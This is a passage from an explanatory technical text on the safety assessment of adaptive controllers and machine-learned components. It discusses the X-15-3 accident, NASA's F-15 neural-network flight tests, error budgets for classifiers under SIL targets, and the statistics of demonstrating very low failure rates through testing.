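Åström's explanation is more useful for designers because it shows when learning is safe, but it doesn't remove the problem. Rohrs and colleagues had already noted that even with rich commands, the amount of error or disturbance a controller can tolerate may be extremely small. Test movements also disturb the plant. Reinforcement learning has the same drawback, because a controller has to try uncertain actions to find out what they do. Test movements would make the machine table's problem worse, because its gain can only rise and every extra movement raises it faster.

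The dispute matters for safety assessment because it concerns a kind of failure that fixed controllers don't have. In a linear controller with fixed parameters, a disturbance can cause errors but cannot make a stable loop unstable. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) called the instability of slow adaptation a new phenomenon, "not observed in feedback systems with fixed parameters". An adaptive controller's stability depends partly on what happens to the equipment in service, so a stability test is valid only for conditions like those tested.

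### The loss of the X-15-3

The best-known accident involving adaptive control happened on 15 November 1967, when the rocket plane X-15-3 broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), it was the only aerospace accident up to then to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

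That system, the MH-96, adjusted the gain automatically. An aircraft's control surfaces push against the air, so in the thin air at high altitude they have to move further to have the same effect, and the controller needs a high gain. In denser air the same gain is too high. The MH-96 had a known tendency to make the surfaces oscillate continuously, which engineers call a limit cycle, when it operated near its maximum gain.

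In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight, which lasted less than five minutes from launch to break-up.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 separates from its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of an experimental probe begins to disturb the electrical system |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers |
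| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and drives the surfaces at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from these oscillations. The limit cycle began 44 seconds after the electrical disturbance ended, which suggests but does not prove that the adaptive controller was then working as designed.

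The accident is still an imperfect example, because other failures contributed to it. It started with an electrical fault in equipment that nobody had tested for flight conditions because it was not considered critical. Adams probably had no reliable control while the fault lasted. One instrument had two display modes, and he seems to have mistaken one for the other. He also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. Ground controllers had clear signs of trouble but kept telling him that the flight looked good. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss to a combination of electrical, flight control and instrument failures and their effect on the pilot's decisions.

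*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reproduces the anomalous behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, then presents a modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability. The paper is good evidence that the gain adjustment could have been better, but it can't show that a better controller would have saved the flight, because the arcing motor and the confusing display would have remained.

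### NASA's F-15 tests

About four decades later, NASA tested a neural-network controller on a modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and small networks added corrections when the aircraft responded differently from a computer model of an ideal aircraft. The pitch network had only seven adjustable weights, which the software could update 80 times a second.

The engineers used all three safeguards described above. They made the dead zones 20% larger than the errors in simulated manoeuvres without a failure, added a damping term that pulled the weights back towards zero, and limited the size of each weight. According to Bosworth, the learning software also ran on a separate computer, and a limiter in the quadruple-redundant flight control system restricted its corrections. The safety of the flight therefore did not depend on the network behaving correctly.

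In the first test, the flight computer froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, to imitate a jam. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but one pilot began to overcorrect in roll, and his own inputs kept the aircraft rocking. In two of his three flights he rated the sideways handling 7, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The other pilot did not have this problem.

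The researchers traced the problem, which the controller's own learning had caused, to one weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. A second weight could have compensated if it had risen from 0.15 to 0.5 in magnitude, but it barely changed during the flight. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was rocking, so this safeguard against learning too much kept the network from correcting the problem.

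The difference between the pilots may matter more for certification than the oscillation does. Without adaptation, the aircraft's response was practically the same for the three simulated jams in the test. With adaptation, the network's weights depended partly on how each pilot flew, and the same software produced noticeably different handling. The pilots were adapting too. After some practice, one rated the jammed aircraft much better with the network switched off.

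In the second test, the engineers changed the feedback to the small forward wings, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Here the network clearly helped. At one of the more severe settings, an 18% fall in the gain of the control loop would have made the aircraft unstable without adaptation, compared with a 44% fall with adaptation.

But the weights did not reliably settle. When the pilot repeated a manoeuvre that sweeps through slow and fast stick movements, the weights kept changing and one hit its limit. After the second sweep, the aircraft followed the ideal response more closely, but the gain had risen again, which left less protection against instability at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that a further rise could have made the controller interact with vibrations in the airframe. The network did not measure the stability margin and would have reacted only once oscillations began.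 The machine table has the same weakness, since its error also falls while its margin shrinks.

### Testing something that changes

A constant failure rate makes all hours of operation interchangeable. A thousand units that each run for 100 hours provide as much evidence as one unit that runs for 100,000. If the rate changes with time, the chance of surviving to time t is

R(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

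and it matters which hours the test covered.

Suppose a company tests a thousand machine tables for 100 hours each, all with a drift of 0.05 mm per second, and records 100,000 hours without a failure. By then the gain has reached 13.9 in every table, and about 44 hours later all thousand become unstable. If the drift varied between tables, the failures would be more spread out, but the first 100 hours would still be a poor guide to the next 100.

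Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure probability changes during a mission, testers would need to estimate it separately for each point in time. Each estimate would require putting the system into a random state typical of that moment and feeding it random inputs. They thought this was unrealistic, since testing life-critical software is already impractical when the probability is constant.

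Adaptive controllers are also harder to test because their state depends on what has happened to them as well as on how long they have run. The controllers in two F-15s with the same flying hours could have different learned weights because different pilots had flown the aircraft. A tester would need a representative sample of histories, which is much harder to collect than a representative sample of inputs.

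A regular restart can make testing easier. If the machine table returns to a gain of zero every night, a drift of 0.05 mm per second raises the gain to only about 8.7 by the next restart. Each day then resembles the last, so a full-day test under realistic conditions is relevant to later days. Operators of Ladkin's reactor shutdown device similarly clear its memory after every command. The drawback is that the controller has to relearn everything each morning. Recording the gain is another easy precaution, since in this example the gain reveals the problem days before the error does.

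### When engineers can assure bounded adaptation

If a controller's parameters cannot leave a fixed range, engineers can try to verify the whole range instead of a single design. This is easy for the machine table, where the gain is at most 10 and the delay is at most 0.15 seconds. Their product is at most 1.5, below the stability limit of π/2, so every fixed gain in the range is stable.

The check becomes harder as the number of parameters grows. If each of the F-15's seven pitch weights is limited to a range, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of extreme values, which a computer can simulate quickly. A network with a thousand weights has about 10³⁰¹ such combinations, and the worst combination may not be among them.

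Checking each fixed setting may also not be enough, because changing the parameters can itself destabilise a system. In the simulation with the rapid command, Rohrs and colleagues saw violent instability while the parameters were still well inside the region that a fixed-parameter analysis had marked as stable. An assurance argument therefore has to cover how the parameters change as well as which values they can take.

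*Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves that a carefully designed parameter limit protects an adaptive controller against unmodelled dynamics, provided the plant is linear and its full internal state can be measured. Nguyen, at NASA, modified the adaptation rule so that engineers can analyse the controlled plant with standard linear methods when learning is very fast. He applied this to the Rohrs example.

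Such proofs hold only if their assumptions about the plant are correct, and keeping the parameters within limits does not guarantee that the controller will behave well. The limits on the weights in the F-15's controller did not prevent the rocking in roll. Assurance is most realistic for a controller with a few parameters, a well-understood plant and limits enforced by separate software that does not learn. Adaptation could be most useful in a badly damaged aircraft, but assurance is least realistic there because nobody knows the new dynamics in advance.

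## Can a model's error rate be entered as if it were a hardware failure rate?

Unlike a controller that keeps learning, a frozen model has a lasting error rate, at least in a given environment. The obvious way to account for its errors is to add that rate to the hardware failure rates. Engineers disagree about whether this corrects the calculation or only makes it look complete.

### Spending part of the budget on the model

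Braband and Schäbe, who work in railway safety at Siemens Mobility and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland, make the most direct proposal in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They start from the premise that a hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box. The required SIL depends on the consequences of the system doing the wrong thing, so it is the same whether the system contains relays, code or a trained model. The numerical target for that SIL limits dangerous failures, and Braband and Schäbe would allocate part of that allowance to the model's wrong decisions.

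In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail on at most 0.1 of demands. They give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the model, then divide the model's share again, because its developers know its error rate only from a sample. The model sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number. Measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the model answers "right" whenever the number exceeds a threshold z. If the dangerous mistake is to call a left object "right", its probability is

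α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe allow α = 0.025. Since m and σ are estimates from training data, either could be too low, so they replace both with cautious upper bounds. They then set aside γ = 0.0125 for the chance that the true mean lies beyond its bound, and the same again for the standard deviation. The total, α + 2γ, is 0.05.

If the developers knew m and σ exactly, the threshold would have to be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. Because there are only 100 training examples of left objects, the cautious bounds raise it to about 2.56, and the model misclassifies more right objects as "left".

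Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes the bell curve is correct. At SIL 4 the whole budget is 10⁻⁴, and the same split would leave α = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The threshold would be more than four standard deviations from the mean even if m and σ were known exactly, and a hundred examples give almost no evidence about whether the curve still fits that far out. The paper ends by challenging the field to take points in a plane that belong to two classes, choose any learning method, and produce a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard. If nobody can do this, they argue, at least some kinds of learning algorithm are unfit for safety work.

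The justification in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) is weak because it describes the model's software as behaving randomly, but a frozen model is deterministic. Braband and Schäbe concede that one could call a model's errors systematic, because they recur. They ask whether anyone may put a system into service knowing that it reacts wrongly to certain inputs, and tentatively answer that railways will have to tolerate some errors and therefore a certain hazard rate.

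This has a precedent, since Littlewood defended failure probabilities for the repeatable errors of ordinary software too. The budget proposal also has the practical advantage that it would work within existing standards.

### An error per demand is not a rate per hour

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, points out that the 80–99% accuracy typical of AI models falls short of the hazard rates SIL targets require. For SIL 4 on the railway, the tolerable rate is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. The gap is real, but accuracy is a share of decisions, while a hazard rate is a number of events per hour. To convert one to the other, an engineer needs to know how often a dangerous situation arises and how many decisions the model makes while it lasts.

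Inspection also reduces the hardware's contribution to the PFD but not the model's. With annual inspections, the machine guard in the vault that people rarely enter has a hardware PFD of about 9 × 10⁻⁴. Its model misses one entry in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, which brings the total to just under 10⁻³. Weekly inspections would cut the hardware's part to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the total would still be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ because inspecting the model doesn't change how it works. The miss rate should therefore be entered as a fixed probability per demand, since entering it as a λ would imply that inspection reduces it.

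### Twelve pictures of a no-entry sign

Pai enters the model's errors as a probability from the start. His example is an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. When the network detects one, the system warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a warning malfunction counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

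Pai's fault tree for that malfunction follows standard practice in including random hardware failures and omitting logic errors in conventional software. It departs from that practice by adding a basic event for insufficient performance of the learned component, so it assigns a probability to the neural network's mistakes but not to mistakes in the conventional software.

An earlier safety assessment allowed the learned component a 4 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing a sign per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one failure in 5,000 operations.

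The network doesn't have to recognise the sign in every picture. It examines 12 images in a row, and a simple rule confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. The warning fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

P = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses. The result equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin, and P is then 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows.

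The threshold of six is a design choice. By the same formula, requiring five detections would allow a miss rate of about 0.17, and requiring seven would allow about 0.08. A lower threshold also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and says that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

The attraction of the method is easy to see. Nobody can quickly test for a failure that occurs once in 5,000 taxi operations, but one miss in ten images is easy to measure. Pai also calculates how many test images would be enough. Let ε be the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true error rate, and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. A standard inequality then requires

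n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001, which requires 26,393 images. The images have to be independent of each other, but the inequality holds for any distribution of them, so it requires more images than a sharper method might.

### What if the misses come together?

The aircraft in the example taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the camera has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, so the system has roughly 1.2 seconds to collect its 12 images.

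The camera's view changes little in 1.2 seconds. The sign grows by nearly 30% in the picture, which might help the network recognise it in the later images. But if low sun, dirt on the sign or a smear on the lens hides it in the first image, the same thing will probably hide it in the twelfth. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in all 12 images on one approach in ten and in none on the others. The miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the warning fails on one approach in ten, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10⁻⁵ for independent misses.

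Less extreme patterns also break the target. In every row of the following table, the network misses the sign in 10% of all images.

| How the misses occur | Chance that the warning fails | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| 1 approach in 1,000 has every image missed, the rest occur independently | 0.001 | 5 times |
| 1 approach in 100 has every image missed, the rest occur independently | 0.01 | 50 times |
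| 1 approach in 20 is in poor light, where each image has a 50% chance of a miss | 0.019 | 97 times |
| 1 approach in 10 has every image missed | 0.1 | 500 times |
| About 1 approach in 6 has exactly seven images missed | 0.17 | 860 times |

The poor-light row is perhaps the most realistic. In that row, the images within an approach are independent, and the only departure from Pai's assumption is that some approaches are harder than others. Herd and colleagues found such differences between weather conditions, though for people on roads rather than airport signs.

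The table also shows that, with an average miss rate of 10%, the network stays within the target only if no more than about one approach in 6,700 is completely spoiled by a bad view. At that level, neither the quality of the other approaches nor a more accurate measurement of the average matters much.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, since they form a time series of one scene. He defends the method in two ways. First, he uses the binomial model only to set the requirements, and whoever verifies the system has to use real, correlated sequences. Second, the requirements meet the target by construction, because random behaviour lies between the ideal case, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is consistently wrong.

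The first defence works for one of his requirements, that the probability of missing a sign be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A large enough test on whole approaches would expose a network that fails in any of the patterns in the table. But the safety argument then depends on that test, and the per-image limit of 0.1 adds little. A network that misses every image in one approach out of ten would exceed the limit for whole approaches by a factor of 500, yet it would pass the per-image requirement even on real sequences, because the average miss rate is the same however the misses are arranged.

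The second defence fails because the construction guarantees the target only if the misses are independent. Random behaviour lies between the ideal and the worst case, so a limit derived from it cannot cover cases that are worse than random.

An engineer could derive a limit that holds for any pattern of misses. A warning fails only if there are at least seven misses, so the chance of failure can't exceed the average number of misses per approach divided by seven, or 12p/7. To keep this below 2 × 10⁻⁴, p has to be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 860 times stricter than 0.1. The limit a real system needs lies somewhere between the two, depending on how strongly its misses cluster. Pai gives no measurements of this clustering.

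The figure of 26,393 images has the same weakness. If the images come from real approaches, with 12 closely similar images from each, they may provide little more evidence than 2,200 independent images. A network that just met the target would average 0.44 failures across those 2,200 approaches, so the test would probably contain no failed warnings.

Pai's limit is still useful for rejecting bad candidates. Clustering usually makes failure more likely, so a network that misses the sign in a quarter of the images has little chance of meeting the target, and its developers can find that out with little effort. Using the limit is also more transparent than leaving the branch out of the tree. However, a network that meets the limit has not been shown to make the aircraft warn its crew.

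*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, treats stochastic independence more carefully, requiring engineers to show it and proposing a statistical method for doing so. It also leaves some values in its hazard-rate formula as symbols until reliable figures exist, so that readers can see how much each one matters. This is better than guessing the values when a detector's misses may cluster.

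### Does the number hide the cause?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design problems that cause the harm. Fault trees and failure modes analysis suit hardware, Khlaaf argues, because engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it stops doing it. Learned systems add a further difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf therefore calls determining failure probabilities for AI an open problem.

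One of the paper's examples is a program that classifies skin cancers. The hazard is that the training data represent some groups of patients poorly, so the program is more likely to miss a cancer on skin that isn't white. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it misses 1% of cancers in 95% of patients and 21% in the other 5%. Its overall miss rate is 2%. A fault tree with the basic event "program misses a cancer, 0.02" could be accurate without giving anyone a reason to look at the training data.

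In Pai's tree, the branch for the learned component also ends at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Low sun, worn paint and wet tarmac don't appear below it, although each might need a different remedy. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024), discussing a planned driverless light railway in Berlin, similarly warns that purely statistical measures can overlook rare situations in which a model consistently performs poorly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) holds that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

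An error rate cannot include harm that a system does while meeting its specification, as in the A320 accident at Warsaw, but Khlaaf also argues that safety engineers have to consider such harm.

A defender of the budget approach can reply that engineers can use a number and still search for causes. For example, an analyst can add branches for low sun and worn paint below Pai's basic event. Ashmore's example of the three components also showed that, without a number, engineers may spend their money on the wrong part. Khlaaf's alternative needs numbers too. Analysts define the conditions in which a system will work, then rank each possible hazard by severity and likelihood. In one example, "occasional" means a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. The paper leaves how to find such likelihoods to future research.

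So Khlaaf is right that you can't tell from an error rate why a system is dangerous, but that isn't a reason to leave the error out of the calculation. The more practical worry is that once someone has entered the number and the total fits the budget, the team has met its target and has less reason to keep looking for conditions like the overalls or the low sun. Entering each known condition separately would reduce that danger, though it can't help with conditions that nobody has thought of.

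### Fields that already count fault-free errors

Some engineers have long quantified the risk of harm from equipment that has no fault, most clearly in satellite navigation. A pilot using it to descend towards a runway is in danger if the indicated position is badly wrong and no warning appears. This can happen even when every satellite and receiver works, because atmospheric delays, signal reflections and noise sometimes combine into a large error.

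The receiver therefore keeps calculating how large its vertical error could be. It takes an error variance σᵢ² for each satellite, weights it by a factor sᵢ that depends on where the satellite is in the sky, and adds up the results:

σ² = Σᵢ sᵢ² σᵢ²

In satellite-based systems that guide aircraft on approach, the receiver multiplies σ, the standard deviation of the position error, by 5.33 to get an error bound. If errors are normally distributed, the probability of exceeding this bound is about 10⁻⁷. The receiver withdraws the guidance if the bound exceeds a fixed limit, which is 35 metres for a common type of approach. A σ of 5 metres gives a bound of 27 metres, so the approach can continue, but a σ of 7 metres gives 37 metres, and the pilot can no longer use the guidance.

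These errors also persist over time, so the designers counted each approach as one independent sample in the 10⁻⁷ figure, even though a receiver may calculate 150 positions during a two-and-a-half-minute approach. By the same reasoning, Pai's 12 images in 1.2 seconds would count as one sample.

Automatic landing has a comparable rule. European certification standards limit the probability of touching down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway to one in a million landings, and set the same limit for landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centre line. Gusts and small errors in the guidance beam can cause either, even when every component is working. Manufacturers simulate large numbers of landings with varying wind, weight and beam errors, and check the simulation against flight tests. They must also repeat the calculation with one variable held at its worst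 permitted value, in which case the limit is one in 100,000.

The third precedent comes closest to the machine guard. IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people, sets a minimum probability that the sensor's output is good enough. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, give the condition as

P > 1 − L/D

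where L is the highest PFH allowed and D is how often the sensor has to act. For the guard, with a SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour and ten entries an hour, P has to exceed 1 − 10⁻⁷. The guard could miss one person in ten million at most, and it misses one in 10,000. For SIL 3, the specification's own table requires 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and four demands an hour.

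Morikawa and Matsubara propose applying the condition to learned components, and use a learned distance sensor as an example. They assume its errors follow a normal distribution. To satisfy the SIL 3 condition, the machine would then have to tolerate errors of up to about 5.6 standard deviations in either direction, or about 11 centimetres if the standard deviation is 2 centimetres. They rate this as one of the two cheapest of the five approaches they compare, but note a lack of experience with it.

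That calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose the sensor is as accurate as the curve predicts except for one reading in a million, when it misses the object and reports the distance to the wall behind. That is 40 times as many dangerous readings as SIL 3 allows. A test with 10,000 readings would have a 99% chance of containing none of these errors, in which case its results would fit the curve closely.

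Satellite navigation relies on the same curve, but its engineers have physical reasons for the error distribution they assume. They know the main sources of error, can study each separately, and deliberately overstate σ where the real errors might have a fatter tail. During the solar storms of late October 2003, the American system WAAS detected that its estimates of conditions in the upper atmosphere had become unreliable and withdrew vertical guidance for hours. The variables in automatic landing are also few and measurable, and engineers have decades of data on wind.

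Learned perception has no such error model. Missing a person is not just a larger version of a small error, so a long run of good detections does not show how close the next image is to a miss. Detection depends on clothing, posture, lighting and whatever else the network has learned to rely on, and nobody has a complete list of these variables. The network also does not reliably detect when conditions have become too difficult for it.

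Some models come closer than others to having an error rate worth entering. Braband and Schäbe expect a safety case to be easier for data with a known structure, such as physical sensor readings, and for learning methods that engineers understand better than neural networks. A small model that estimates temperature from three pressure readings could have such an error rate, but a model that detects people in pictures is much further from having one.

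Even so, a maker of machine guards could adopt some rules from the older fields now. It could follow satellite navigation in counting each entry as one trial, however many pictures the camera takes of it. It could also follow automatic landing in holding one variable at its worst permitted value. For the guard that misses only people in box-coloured overalls, that variable is clothing, and holding it at its worst would raise the miss rate from one in 10,000 to one in one, which is more than any failure budget allows.

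## How much evidence would establish an acceptable rate?

A maker has to show that a model's error rate is low enough before entering it in a failure budget. The simplest evidence is a long period of operation without a dangerous error.

Suppose the machine guard makes dangerous errors at a constant rate λ, and testers run it for n hours. The chance that they see no error is e^(−λn), the same formula as for the survival of a hardware part. A high rate would make a clean test unlikely, so the testers can reject every rate for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where

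e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n failure-free hours, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 uses the same formula for test driving. The required distance is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the tolerated chance of passing a system that isn't good enough.

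To match the guard's hardware figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the model would need 15 million hours without a dangerous error. That is about 1,700 years on one unit, or 20 months on a thousand.

A model that only just met the target would almost certainly fail this test, because it would make three errors on average in that time. To have an even chance of passing, a model needs an error rate about four times lower than the target, and for a 90% chance, 28 times lower. Testers can allow one error if they run the test for 4.7/λ hours instead of 3/λ, but they have to decide this in advance, because extending a test after seeing an error raises the chance of passing a bad system.

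They can also send people past the guard more often. At ten entries an hour, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per entry, and demonstrating it requires 150 million entries without a miss. At one entry every ten seconds, testing a single guard would take 48 years. The upper limit of SIL 1 requires only 3 million entries, which would take less than a year. That is practical if the people, clothes and lighting in the test are typical of the factory.

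Engineers got the hardware figure by adding up the known failure rates of the guard's parts, so they didn't have to run a guard for 1,700 years. They can't do this for a trained model because it has no parts with known failure rates.

### Tests that would take a million years

Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure.

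| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours (1,141,550 years) |
| 10 | 10⁹ hours (114,155 years) |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours (11,415 years) |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours (114 years) |

Testing to establish the 95% bound takes three times as long. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

They also checked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

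Testing takes less time for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. This helps the maker of an emergency shutdown device, but not the maker of a camera system that examines ten pictures a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a parallel result in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. In its simplest form, an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is then

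t / (t + s)

A system that has run for t hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another t hours. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without a failure.

### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually have other evidence besides the test results. They may have reviewed the development process or seen similar products in service. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. However, it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one.

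Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less, only the few probabilities that the evidence supports. It then finds the least favourable result among all the prior distributions that fit them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), an assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% confident that the next 46 will succeed, which is the hundred-to-one ratio from the formula above. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that the failure probability lies below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, the conservative method requires 46,861 demands.

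The method can also reduce testing if the assessor has good evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that detects unsafe driving. Before the monitor goes into operation, the assessor is 90% confident that it meets a development target of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per classification, and wants to be 95% confident in some looser bound.

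Their theorem identifies the most sceptical position that fits these beliefs. If the monitor is good, it is only just good enough to meet the target. If it is bad, it is only just worse than the bound, so its errors are hard to expose. After n classifications without an error, the assessor's confidence is therefore at least

C = a(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [a(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where a is the prior confidence, p₀ the development target and b the bound. For a bound of one error in a billion classifications, the formula gives these requirements:

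| Prior confidence in the target | Failure-free classifications needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 840 million |
| 94% | 220 million |
| 95% | None |

The 3/n rule, which uses no prior evidence, requires 3 billion. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system meets the target therefore needs no less testing, while one who starts at 95% needs none. If the assessor starts at 90%, most of the final confidence comes from the prior, so a regulator should examine the reasons for the 90% at least as closely as the test log.

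Even 840 million classifications, which take 2.7 years at ten a second, may not be enough for a safety claim. At that speed, one dangerous error per billion classifications is too many even for SIL 1.

### Correlated tests and incomplete logs

All these formulas assume that the tests are independent, which is doubtful for a camera that takes many pictures of the same scene. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the result. In 2026 they calculated the effect of letting the chance of an error depend on the outcome of the previous classification. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, failure-free operation first raises the worst-case confidence and then lowers it, eventually to zero.

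A very long run without errors may mean that conditions stayed easy. If the guard correctly classifies a million pictures of an empty floor, its makers have learned almost nothing about whether it can detect a person. They would learn more from a thousand cases of people entering the area on different days, in different clothes and light.

A monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and some logs don't record which happened. Salako and Muhammad found that this omission makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but can make an enormous difference after a single failure. In one case, the monitor had completed about 9 × 10¹¹ classifications before it failed. An assessor who knew the type of failure, and had evidence that neither type could be arbitrarily rare, needed about 10¹³ further successes to regain 95% confidence. Without the type, the calculation required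 about a thousandth as many, which was dangerously optimistic.

If the assessor can set a minimum only for the total error rate, no number of successes is enough. It could then still be true that a good monitor never raises a false alarm, so on the most sceptical reading of the evidence, one false alarm proves that the monitor is bad.

### Choosing the tests

Developers often test chosen situations instead of waiting for them to occur in ordinary driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* and found that neither is always better at removing faults.

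Suppose a developer divides 1,000 tests equally among 20 types of situation, including fog and ordinary daylight. Fog makes up 0.1% of driving, and one fault affects a tenth of situations in fog. The 50 fog tests would have a 0.5% chance of missing this fault. If the 1,000 tests were instead drawn at random from all driving, they would include fog about once and have a 90% chance of missing it. But random testing is better at finding a fault that affects 1% of situations in ordinary daylight, which makes up half of driving. It would miss that fault 0.7% of the time, while the 50 daylight tests would miss it 61% of the time.

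Testing chosen scenarios can find faults, but it doesn't directly measure a failure rate. To calculate an overall failure probability from the results, developers have to weight each type of scenario by how often it occurs in service. For a new product, they may know those frequencies only roughly.

Simulation adds another uncertainty, because failure rates in simulation may differ from those in reality. In an illustrative case from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low, so the developers have to improve the simulator itself. This comparison works because near misses are common. If the failure probability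 were one in a million, 500 real situations would almost certainly contain no failures, and a poor simulator could pass the same test.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test driving, including simulation, Bayesian statistics and selected scenarios, and concluded that none could fully replace it. One of the more promising methods is to count hazardous behaviour instead of harm. If only one needless braking in a hundred leads to a collision, the acceptable rate of needless braking is a hundred times that of collisions. The required test distance shrinks by the same factor, but the result is then only as reliable as the one-in-a-hundred estimate.

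Rejecting a system takes far less evidence. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It estimates one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

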